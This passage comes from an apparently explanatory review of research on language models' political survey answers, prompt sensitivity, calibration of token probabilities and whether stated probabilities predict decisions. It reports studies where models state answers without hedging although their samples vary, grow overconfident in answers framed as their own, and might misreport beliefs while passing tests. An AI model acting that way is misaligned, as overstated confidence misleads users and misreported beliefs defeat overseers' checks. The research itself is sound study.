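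In Wang and colleagues' tests, written answers were less sensitive to the order of the options than answers read from the option letters' probabilities in five of the six models. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), also found written answers more robust, except in the one model whose letter answers matched its written ones, where the two were about equally robust.

The mismatch shrank as Llama 2 grew, but Ahnert and colleagues' results suggest that newer models still have the problem. They reversed the order of the options, replaced the letters with the full text of the answers, and measured agreement between the versions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was .27 with first-token probabilities and .76 when the model wrote a free answer and then classified it.

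Some researchers deal with the bias by averaging over many prompts. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, read the option probabilities of eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on the political compass test, under 300 combinations of language, wording, labels and option order. They calculated that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", whatever the statement, would score +4.36 on the social scale, well towards the authoritarian end. Averaging the results from the original and reversed orders of the options and labels brings such a model's score to zero.

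A moderate would score zero, but so would a model that ignores the statements. The smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested scored zero, so its central position is not evidence of centrism. Most of the models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, which the researchers treat as a tendency linked to the content of the statements, though not necessarily a political belief. The scores also shifted systematically when the model wrote a free answer before choosing an option.

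### Forced choices and free answers

The political compass test has four options and no neutral one. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had given it to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to force a choice. When the team left out such instructions, even the most compliant of their ten models failed to choose an option for about a quarter of the 62 propositions, and four models never chose one. The team read 100 of the replies in which the model chose no option. In 95, the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion, and in 63, it argued both sides.

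These replies weaken the case for treating a forced answer as the model's real view. A person who has no opinion on a tax proposal can still tick a box when someone insists, and the tick would show only which box seemed least bad. Some of the prompts even included a warning that the user would lose their job if the model did not choose.

Röttger and colleagues then compared forced choices with longer writing, such as a blog post that had to take a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in its longer answers. Mistral 7B, a small open model, did the same on 23. No proposition moved from disagreement to agreement. This suggests that the models tend to agree with statements on questionnaires, to disagree in essays, or both. Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?*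 describes something similar in early tests by Anthropic, in which training made models more likely to agree with both liberal and conservative statements.

Small changes in wording also had a large effect. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. Both models' overall scores still stayed on the libertarian left under every wording, so a broad leaning can be fairly stable even when many individual answers change.

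Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, repeated the comparison of multiple-choice and free answers on ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They asked the models about ten divisive issues in the United States, Britain and Australia, and used the answers the models chose rather than their token probabilities. For the seven open models, the two kinds of answer were on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of cases. Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring, since the language models that graded the free answers agreed with human graders about which side an answer was on only 80.5% of the time.

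Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also asked each question in the vocabulary of both sides, such as "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The change reversed the model's position in 16.9% of pairs for the open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of pairs in the multiple-choice format, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. The researchers point out that such terms can carry assumptions of their own, so a reversal isn't always irrational. But someone with a settled view on asylum policy would be unlikely to change sides because the question used a different term.

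Factual answers also change with the prompt, though less than answers about opinions and values. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts given to four families of models and counted how often each model gave its own most common answer. When questions were paraphrased, models did so 94% of the time on factual questions and 89% on questions about opinions and values. When the layout changed, such as the spacing and separators, the figures were 87% and 74%.

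*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) provides contrary evidence from real parliamentary motions, which are more specific than most of the compass test's propositions. Small models sometimes switched between "for" and "against" when the prompt changed, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were highly stable, and the models' overall political leanings persisted through every rewording. GPT-3.5 answered paraphrases inconsistently in Röttger and colleagues' test, so stability seems to depend on the questions as well as the model.

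### Predictable speeches

Lerner and Yvon found that models predict social democrats' texts more easily than nationalists'. Their figures for the European Parliament make this hard to interpret as a political preference.

These figures are perplexities. A perplexity of 18 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had these perplexities for speeches by members of the parliament's political groups between 2009 and 2011:

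| Political group | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 17.7 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 17.8 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy (Eurosceptic right) | 17.9 |
| European United Left (radical left) | 19.7 |
| Liberals | 20.6 |
| Greens | 21.0 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 21.6 |
| Members outside any group | 21.7 |

If low perplexity meant agreement, the model would agree about equally with the two large opposing groups and would prefer the Eurosceptic right to the Greens. Lerner and Yvon cite an early survey of a different model, ChatGPT, whose answers instead matched the programmes of socialist and green parties. The ranking in the table is also hard to explain by any political preference, because it doesn't run from left to right or from right to left.

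Perplexity is a weak signal of agreement. A speech of 100 tokens with a perplexity of 17.7 has an improbability of about 415 bits. Suppose the speaker's position depends on one word, and the model gives "support" a probability of .8 there and "oppose" .2. Changing "support" to "oppose" adds 2 bits and raises the perplexity only to about 17.9. A single surname with a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits. Over a whole speech, names, subject matter and style can easily hide the effect of the words that state a position.

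The words may be a translator's rather than the politician's. Lerner and Yvon used a collection that has every sentence in 21 languages, so at least 20 versions of each sentence are translations.

### What a survey would need to show endorsement

A survey that claims a model endorses higher taxes would first need to show that the model's answers stay on the same side when researchers paraphrase the question, reverse the options and change the labels. The differences between models also have to be larger than this variation. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) gave 12 models questions about cultural values and found that measurement noise exceeded the differences between models in 42% of model-question combinations.

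The model should also take the same side in free writing, when it isn't told to choose. If it usually declines or argues both sides there, a forced answer is weak evidence of a stance, however high its probability. The position should also extend to related questions. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, lists this as an assumption behind surveys of models that often goes untested. If a model supports "higher taxes on the rich" but opposes every specific way of raising them, there is little reason to say it endorses the general statement.

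Claude Haiku 5.5 passed one of these tests but did less well on another. Loaded vocabulary almost never reversed its multiple-choice answers, but its answers to users who described themselves as liberal and as conservative differed by an average of 0.61 points on a five-point scale. The open models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested in this way had wider gaps, between 0.83 and 1.48 points. A person may also soften an opinion to suit the listener, so a model could have a view and still vary its answers somewhat. But if it supports a policy with one user and opposes it with another, it is hard to say which answer it endorses.

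Researchers must also ask the model for its own position. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports "endorsement scores" for tweets and news, but in one prompt the researchers asked how far the model would support the content "As an average social media user". Even a perfectly stable reply to that prompt would be a forecast about social media users. The replies were also not very stable. When the researchers changed the wording and reversed the five-point scale, tweet ratings moved by an average of 1.05 points.

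Role-play can produce firmer answers, but it has the same problem. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through unfolding scenarios, including one in which the model plays the parent of a school sports captain. Commitment to a stance, on a scale from 0 to 5, averaged 4.47 in the scenarios and 3.08 for direct questions. But the scenarios are designed to push the model to take a side, and in the later stages its answers became more sensitive to paraphrasing. The firmer stance may therefore belong to the character the model is playing rather than to the model itself.

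A model that passes all these tests might still be consistently predicting what a certain kind of person would say, so researchers also test whether the model disowns the text when asked about it later. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the setting tested. Researchers whose survey met these conditions could reasonably conclude that a particular chatbot favours higher taxes on the rich when users ask about tax in English. They would have to test other subjects and languages before calling the chatbot left-wing.

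## Measurements of how well probabilities match correctness

On many questions of fact, a language model's probabilities predict quite well how often it will be right. This is the strongest evidence for reading probability as confidence. How closely the probabilities match correctness depends on how developers trained the model, the kind of question, and which probability the researcher looks at. If a model gives "raise" a probability of 62% when asked whether the government should raise or cut taxes, nobody can check whether it is right 62% of the time, because such questions have no answer key.

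### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. In an invented quiz, a model gives 100 answers:

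| Average confidence in the bin | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .55 | 20 | 12 | .60 | .05 | .010 |
| .75 | 30 | 18 | .60 | .15 | .045 |
| .95 | 50 | 40 | .80 | .15 | .075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of .13. The model is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. If we put all 100 answers in one bin, the average confidence is .81 and the accuracy .70, so the ECE falls to .11 although no answer has changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that ECE depends on such choices and that researchers rarely justify them.

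A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. A program that attached a confidence of .70 to every answer in this quiz would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't show which 30 answers were wrong. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model in the table scores .62, and the program that always reports .70 scores .50, the same as guessing.

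### Before and after post-training

Early studies used multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that base models' probabilities for the answer letters were often well calibrated, especially in larger models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that post-training had worsened the model's calibration.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) made the same comparison on six open models, using multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. It treated each question's four options as separate predictions, so to be well calibrated, a model also had to give suitably low probabilities to the wrong options.

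| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | .066 | .167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | .057 | .109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | .043 | .242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | .040 | .137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | .062 | .421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | .103 | .245 |

Post-training improved every model's accuracy, but the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from .06 to .22 when the post-trained models were prompted in the usual chat format. Without that format, their average was .19, so most of the increase comes from the training itself. The increase varies a lot between models. The post-trained Llama 3.1 70B is about as well calibrated as the base version of Gemma 3 27B, so users can't judge how far to trust a probability just from knowing that a model was post-trained.

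Developers could publish these figures for their newest models but mostly don't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine recent technical reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Grouping answers by meaning

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. If someone asks for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of a single answer is split among several wordings. To account for this, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, had a model answer each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, reduced every answer to a short form, and grouped the answers that meant the same thing. For most open-ended answers, another language model did the grouping.

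The model's semantic confidence is the share of its answers that fall in the largest group with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the semantic confidence is 70%. The model counts as right if the largest group has the right answer. This method is similar to the additive bridge principle, which adds up the probabilities of every way of saying yes. Nakkiran and colleagues extend it to any answer and check the result against an answer key.

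More than 650 tests covered base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contain factual questions, with ordinary trivia in TriviaQA and deliberately hard questions in SimpleQA. The other two contain mathematics problems, at primary-school level in GSM8K and mostly at competition level in OpenMathInstruct-2. Every prompt included five worked examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or by reasoning step by step.

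Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration was about the same for small and large models, and for accurate and inaccurate ones. A weak model gets more questions wrong, but its 50 answers to each question also vary more, so its confidence is lower.

Sorting answers by meaning doesn't account for the wording of the question, which can also affect the answers. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled answers to several paraphrases of each question, such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" This separated right answers from wrong ones better than taking the same number of samples from one wording. Averaging over several wordings can therefore help predict errors, but it doesn't answer Keeling and Street's objection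 about which wording gives the model's credence.

### Why predicting text can be enough

Pretraining scores a model on tokens and never on meanings, so this result needs explaining. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on a large set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could multiply the probability of every string in the largest group by 6/7, and the probability of every other string by 4/3. The group would then have 60% of the probability and everything else 40%, with the balance between different wordings unchanged. The part of the average loss that depends on the group would fall from

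−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

to

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

A miscalibrated model therefore has a higher loss than it needs to. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version of this: a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no rule of the form "if your confidence is 70%, change it to 60%" would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining makes such improvements whenever the network can easily learn them. They have only partial proofs of this, but the assumption is modest because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor.

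A model generates one token at a time, which makes some of these improvements hard to learn. To lower the total probability of answers that mean Paris, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, when the answer could still begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The". It can do that only if the network can already estimate how likely its answer is to mean Paris, though it doesn't need to estimate whether Paris is correct. Calibration should therefore appear when a model can predict its own answer from the question alone.

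Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on had to predict the distribution of the model's final answers to a GSM8K problem immediately after reading it. Models whose add-ons predicted this distribution well were well calibrated. The add-ons mostly failed when the original model reasoned step by step, and calibration was poor in those cases.

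### Where reward training and reasoning break it

The theory covers only training with cross-entropy loss, which developers use for pretraining and for training on sample responses. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a version trained on sample responses and a third that had also gone through direct preference optimisation. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Because the three versions differ mainly in the training under study, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated chatbots. Across the wider set of models, those that had been post-trained were typically overconfident.

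Step-by-step reasoning affected base models differently, making them underconfident at mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of them. Suppose 30 attempts at a problem give the answer 18 and the other 20 give many different wrong numbers. The semantic confidence is 60%, but the most common answer is correct on nearly all problems with a split like this, so the 60% understates how likely it is to be right.

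Reading the probability of the final answer after the model has finished reasoning creates the opposite problem. This probability is conditional on the working, and it stays high when the working is wrong. If the working contains the mistake 7 × 8 = 54, "54" is very likely to follow "so the answer is". Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured the effect on five open models and three sets of mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 35% of the hardest set, and the probabilities of its final answers had an ECE of .62. Assigning a probability of 1 to every one of those answers would have given an ECE of .65.

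Averaging the token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. Ma and colleagues found that responses with wrong answers had slightly lower probabilities on average, and that these small differences added up over a long response, even though the average included many unimportant words. The improvement was often limited. For Llama on the hardest problem set, the ECE fell only to .46.

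### Facts and political questions

Most texts that name the director of *Fight Club* agree. If a base model splits its probability among several directors, the main reason is that it hasn't learned the fact, which also makes its answer likely to be wrong. The same can happen when a model is asked who was the first woman to climb an obscure mountain.

With a political question, more knowledge doesn't remove the spread of probability across answers. In the example of two camps, the probability of 0.62 for "raise" is already perfectly calibrated as a guess at what the next author wrote. But the documents contain no agreed answer on whether the government should raise taxes, so we can't use them to score the probability as an answer to that question.

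In the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, an answer is correct if it matches the data, even if it is false. Answer keys to trivia questions usually agree with what people write, so the difference between matching the data and being true is easier to see with popular myths. Suppose that 80% of texts on each of 100 questions repeat a myth and a base model reproduces that share. Its semantic confidence in the myths is 80%, which matches the text, but its accuracy is zero, so its ECE against the truth is .80. Nakkiran and colleagues accept that models may be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because those questions don't match the training text in the way their theory requires.

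Wagner and Abend's point that the share of people who hold an opinion isn't the probability that it's right also applies to answer keys. One earlier study they discuss defined a model as calibrated if its probabilities matched the shares of human annotators who chose each label. Such a match shows only that the model can predict how annotators' choices will be divided among the labels.

Good calibration on trivia doesn't show that a model's probabilities are calibrated on politics. A base model might well be right about 80% of the trivia questions where it gives its answer a probability of 80%, and also give a political statement a probability of 80% because authors who favour it write more. Although the same network and training produce both numbers, we can use only the trivia one to estimate how likely the model is to be right.

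### Chance events

Chance events have agreed probabilities, which can be compared with the probabilities a model gives its answers. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten tasks, such as rolling a die or picking a playing card, and asked for the result alone. The models did each task five times with a plain prompt and five times with a prompt that specified a fair or random choice. Both models answered 4 every time they were asked to roll a die. GPT-4.1 gave that answer an average probability of .96 with the plain prompt and .92 when the prompt said the die was fair, although the chance of a 4 is .17. When the prompt told DeepSeek-Chat to choose a card uniformly at random, the average probability of its choice rose from .60 to .99, although the chance of picking any given card is 1 in 52, or .02.

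This is a serious fault in a dice simulator, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4.1 expects real dice to land on 4. As with the biased coin, the task was to give one result, not to estimate its probability, and 4 is a valid roll. The .96 correctly indicates that GPT-4.1 will nearly always write "4". It would be about .79 too high as a measure of confidence that a real die will land on 4.

### When the likelier answer is right

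Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found that trusting the more probable of two answers from the same model often doesn't work. They studied open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on six tests covering mathematics, science, medicine, programming and following instructions.

Across questions in the same test, responses with higher probabilities were usually more likely to be right. This relationship was strongest on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. On the instruction-following test, however, base models' more probable responses were more often wrong. The relationship also tended to be weaker where the model was less accurate, which is where users most need a warning about errors.

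Zenn and Geiping then compared 32 responses to the same question. On five of the six tests, the correlation between probability and correctness was negative about as often as it was positive, and averaged roughly zero. Only MATH500 had a positive average. When they combined the responses by voting, giving more probable responses more weight often did worse than counting every response equally.

These results are consistent with each other if probability mainly reflects how easy a question is. Easy questions tend to get responses that are both probable and correct, so probability and correctness are related across questions. Responses to the same question share its difficulty, so their probabilities depend more on length and phrasing. A long, correct solution can therefore be less probable than a short, wrong one.

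Making a model write more probable text doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Zenn and Geiping tried eight methods of choosing tokens. Changing a method's settings usually raised the probability of the responses, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Their ICML conference abstract reports better results for methods that moderately favour responses that are probable as a whole. These methods often produced responses that were both more probable and more accurate than those from ordinary low-temperature sampling. Methods that search for the single most probable response often found responses that were more probable but less accurate.

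### Confidence in its own answers

In chat, a model usually judges answers that appear as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this affects the model's confidence by placing the same answer in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation. They measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to "True", by a percentage it wrote, and by its choice from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high".

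All six post-trained models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own. On average, confidence rose by 16 percentage points when measured by the probability of "True", 18 points when measured by written percentages and 27 points when measured by phrases. The ECE also rose, by .10, .18 and .26. The effect varied widely. With written percentages, for example, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also became more confident, by 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures.

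The researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn themselves, including options the model would have rejected, so the experiment measures what happens when a model treats an answer as its own. The request for a percentage also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so some of the effect may come from the wording.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having apparently written an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, on the assumption that it would have written something else if it had been unsure. That inference is reasonable when the model did write the answer and is usually right. But here the answers were falsely attributed to the model, and its confidence rose for right and wrong answers alike. Flattery of the user can't explain the result, since it would have raised confidence in the user's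 answers instead.

The four options exclude one another, so coherent confidences would add up to 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. Moving an answer into the user's turn, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend, is an easy way to reduce overconfidence, but the resulting confidences are still too incoherent to be credences in the ordinary sense.

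### Whether decisive wording is unfaithful

A chatbot might state flatly that someone was born in 1961 and give other years when a user repeats the question. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call this unfaithful. They define a response's decisiveness as the probability that a reader would give its claim on the basis of the wording alone. To measure confidence, they sampled 20 more answers and counted the share that didn't contradict the first. For one claim,

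faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

If the chatbot says "1961" without a hedge and 12 of the 20 samples are compatible with that, its decisiveness is about 1, its confidence is .6, and its faithfulness is .6. Yona and colleagues averaged the faithfulness scores, giving every level of confidence equal weight, so a model that never hedged would score about .5. Five models from Google and OpenAI, all now outdated, scored between .52 and .57 with an ordinary prompt because they never hedged. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores a little, to .70 at best. Even then, the hedges were only weakly related to how much the answers varied.

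This is one of the comparisons that Wagner and Abend call a category error, because a model that aims for accuracy should repeat its best guess however unsure it is. They have found a flaw in the measure. If a model always gives the same birth date but adds that it is only half sure, its samples agree perfectly, so its confidence is 1, its decisiveness is .5 and its faithfulness is .5. The measure penalises the hedge even if the model gets about half of such dates right, in which case the hedge gives users the accurate estimate of reliability they need.

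But the main finding of Yona and colleagues concerns models whose answers did vary, and the objection doesn't justify leaving out a hedge in those cases. Results from Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that, on trivia questions, agreement among short answers roughly matches accuracy in base models and tends to exceed it in post-trained ones. If only 12 of 20 answers agree, the most common one probably has about a 60% chance of being right, or less. Stating it without a hedge then misleads the user, whatever the model was aiming at. Varied answers are therefore good evidence that a hedge is needed, though agreement doesn't reliably show that the model can do without one.

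Wagner and Abend also count the widespread finding of overconfidence as support for their view. Post-trained models fit that view, but base models don't. Those that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were also answering questions, yet their probabilities stayed close to their accuracy instead of concentrating on the best guess. Models are also overconfident when asked to state a probability, which is Wagner and Abend's remedy. In the chat tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, written percentages had an expected calibration error (ECE) of .41 to .71. Those percentages directly answered a question about confidence, so calling them miscalibrated isn't a category error.

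"Unfaithful" is also too strong, because it suggests that the model has a definite degree of confidence and misreports it. Twenty samples can show that an answer is unstable, but not that the model has an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

### Predicting correctness without a belief

Ma and colleagues improved the calibration of language models' probabilities without changing the models. They compared the probabilities of final answers with an answer key and fitted a rising curve that converted each probability into the accuracy observed at that level. For Llama 3.1 8B on the hardest problems, this cut the ECE from .62 to .06, and as few as 50 marked answers were often enough for a large improvement. If a model had a credence in its answers, fitting the curve didn't alter it, so the good calibration afterwards can't be evidence of what that credence is.

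Such a curve is a bridge principle learned from data, and it may work only on the kind of questions researchers fitted it to. A curve fitted on the easier GSM8K problems reduced Llama's ECE on the hardest set by .21, but a curve fitted on the hardest set raised its ECE on GSM8K by .19. A company that checks low-confidence answers by hand therefore needs graded examples of the kind of question it handles.

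The evidence from base models is harder to dismiss, because they are calibrated on trivia without an added curve. Something in the network evidently tracks how likely its answers are to match the answer key, and that could be part of having a belief. But the explanation by Nakkiran and colleagues requires only that the network can forecast its own answers and that training has lowered its loss, so it would apply equally to an exam in astrology. A model could match the astrologers' answer key on 80% of the questions where its confidence was 80% without believing that the stars govern our lives.

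## Checking probabilities against actions, internal states and disavowals

Someone who believes in astrology, rather than just knowing enough to pass an exam in it, might consult a horoscope before signing a lease and defend its advice if a friend laughed at it. Similarly, if language models have beliefs and endorse some of what they write, there should be signs of this besides their token probabilities. Researchers have looked for these signs in models' decisions, in their internal activity, and in whether they stand by their words when questioned or pressured.

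### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

If we know that a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of kidney disease, we can predict that she will probably order a test, and that she would bet on the disease at long odds but not at even ones. Wilder contrasts this with an agent so disordered that an observer can't use its response to one situation to predict its response to another. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested which description fits language models better, using nine models and 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

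Smolin and Wilder used 16 prompts for every case. In three, they asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a verbal scale or as a choice of ranges. In the other 13, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Many of these decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise has an average gain of 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1, where p is the probability of disease. The average gain is positive when p is above 20%. Someone who accepts the bet should therefore also screen the patient when told to screen at a probability of 20% or more, or when told that missing a case is four times as bad as a needless test.

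The analysis assumes that a single hidden number between 0 and 1, z, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. The stated probability is a noisy report of z. For each decision, the chance of a "yes" rises with z:

chance of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−[α + β ln(z / (1 − z))]))

Each decision prompt has its own α and β, which set where the model switches from "no" to "yes" and how sharply. For example, with α at 5.55 and β at 4, the model switches at z = .2, answering "yes" 4% of the time when z is .1 and 90% of the time when z is .3. With α at 1.39 and β at 1, it switches at the same point but more gradually, answering "yes" 31% of the time when z is .1 and 63% of the time when z is .3.

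Smolin and Wilder fitted these numbers on some cases and tested them on others. They estimated z from a model's three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases ranked correctly, where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The strongest models scored about .8 to .95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. For the strongest models, formulas fitted on two domains also predicted decisions accurately in the third.

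This is good evidence that a strong model's answers about a case depend on a common estimate of how likely the event is, which supports talk of belief in the interpretationist sense. But the evidence doesn't come from token probabilities. Smolin and Wilder used stated probabilities and decisions that the models wrote after some reasoning, all sampled at a temperature of 1. Their formula also suggests that the token probability of a decision is a poor measure of credence. In the first example, a model with a degree of belief of .3 in kidney disease says "yes" to screening 90% of the time. If it answered without reasoning first, its token probability for "yes" would be .9, which is three times its degree of belief that the patient has the disease.

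The stated probability was a much better guide. For the best models, the single probability they wrote when asked gave over 90% of the above-chance concordance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers. This supports Wagner and Abend's advice to ask for a probability outright, although a number that consistently guides a model's decisions can still be badly calibrated.

Weaker models were less consistent across wordings. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't worded as a bet. This isn't necessarily irrational, just as it isn't in people who dislike betting, but the effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

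Smolin and Wilder had two models write five different pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. If z is a degree of belief, it therefore belongs partly to a particular conversation, and a probability from one conversation may be a poor guide to the probability in another.

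Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that models have beliefs. A model that only predicted a competent doctor's answers would also be consistent. They also tested the method on judgments of fact rather than opinions. But fitting z doesn't require an answer key, so researchers could in principle fit a hidden degree of support to a model's votes, advice and budget choices on a few hundred tax proposals. This would test a political stance better than the probability of "raise" in one sentence.

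### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If a model's stated probability captures everything it believes about whether a patient has an illness, its decision should add no information about the illness.

Suppose a model states a 30% probability of an illness for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom have it. It then diagnoses the illness in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If the 30% reflects all the information the model had about each patient, about 30% of each group should be ill. If instead 18 of the 40 (45%) and only 12 of the 60 (20%) are ill, the decisions contain information that the stated probability left out.

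Yamin and colleagues ran this test on four medical tasks. Two used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's statistical model of fever and crying in children. The language models tested were Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. Each stated a probability in one conversation and made a decision in another, where it could also decline to diagnose. All 16 combinations of language model and task failed the test.

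Most of the failures were small. On average, adding the decision to the stated probability cut the error in predicting the illness by 15% for Llama and by 5–6% for the other models, and in several combinations it made no clear difference. The models' decisions also mostly moved in the right direction as their stated probabilities rose, clearly so in nine of the 16 combinations. Only Llama on the fever task was a clear exception.

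Yamin and colleagues describe an agent that fails the test as knowing more than it says, but rounding could also explain the failure. A model might write "25%" for two patients when its internal estimates are .22 and .28, because people like round numbers. If it screens everyone whose internal estimate is above .25, its decisions will separate the two patients even though it isn't deliberately withholding anything. Smolin and Wilder allow for this by treating every answer as a noisy sign of the belief. When they ran a similar test with the inferred belief, z, in place of the stated probability, the strongest models' decisions contained little extra information.

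Passing the test wouldn't prove that the stated probability was the model's belief either. Yamin and colleagues point out that a pass would only mean the test had failed to rule this out, and that a sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass. Their results support using stated probabilities as an approximate guide to a model's decisions. Like Smolin and Wilder, they didn't use token probabilities.

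### Facts that a model encodes but rarely writes

Tests of behaviour can't detect information that never reaches the output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for such information in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers used about 1,700 questions with a single correct answer, such as who wrote a certain book or which company made a certain product. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers. If the correct answer never came up, the researchers added it to the model's answers.

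They then scored every candidate answer in several ways. Some scores came from token probabilities, either of the answer itself or of the word "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. Another came from a linear probe trained on the model's internal activity for other questions. For each method, they counted how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

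| Candidate | Right? | Probability of the answer | Probability of "True" | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | .980 | .465 |
| Volvo | Yes | .012 | .926 | .080 |
| BMW Group | No | .001 | .980 | .065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | .245 | .028 |
| BMW | No | .761 | .941 | .024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | .002 |

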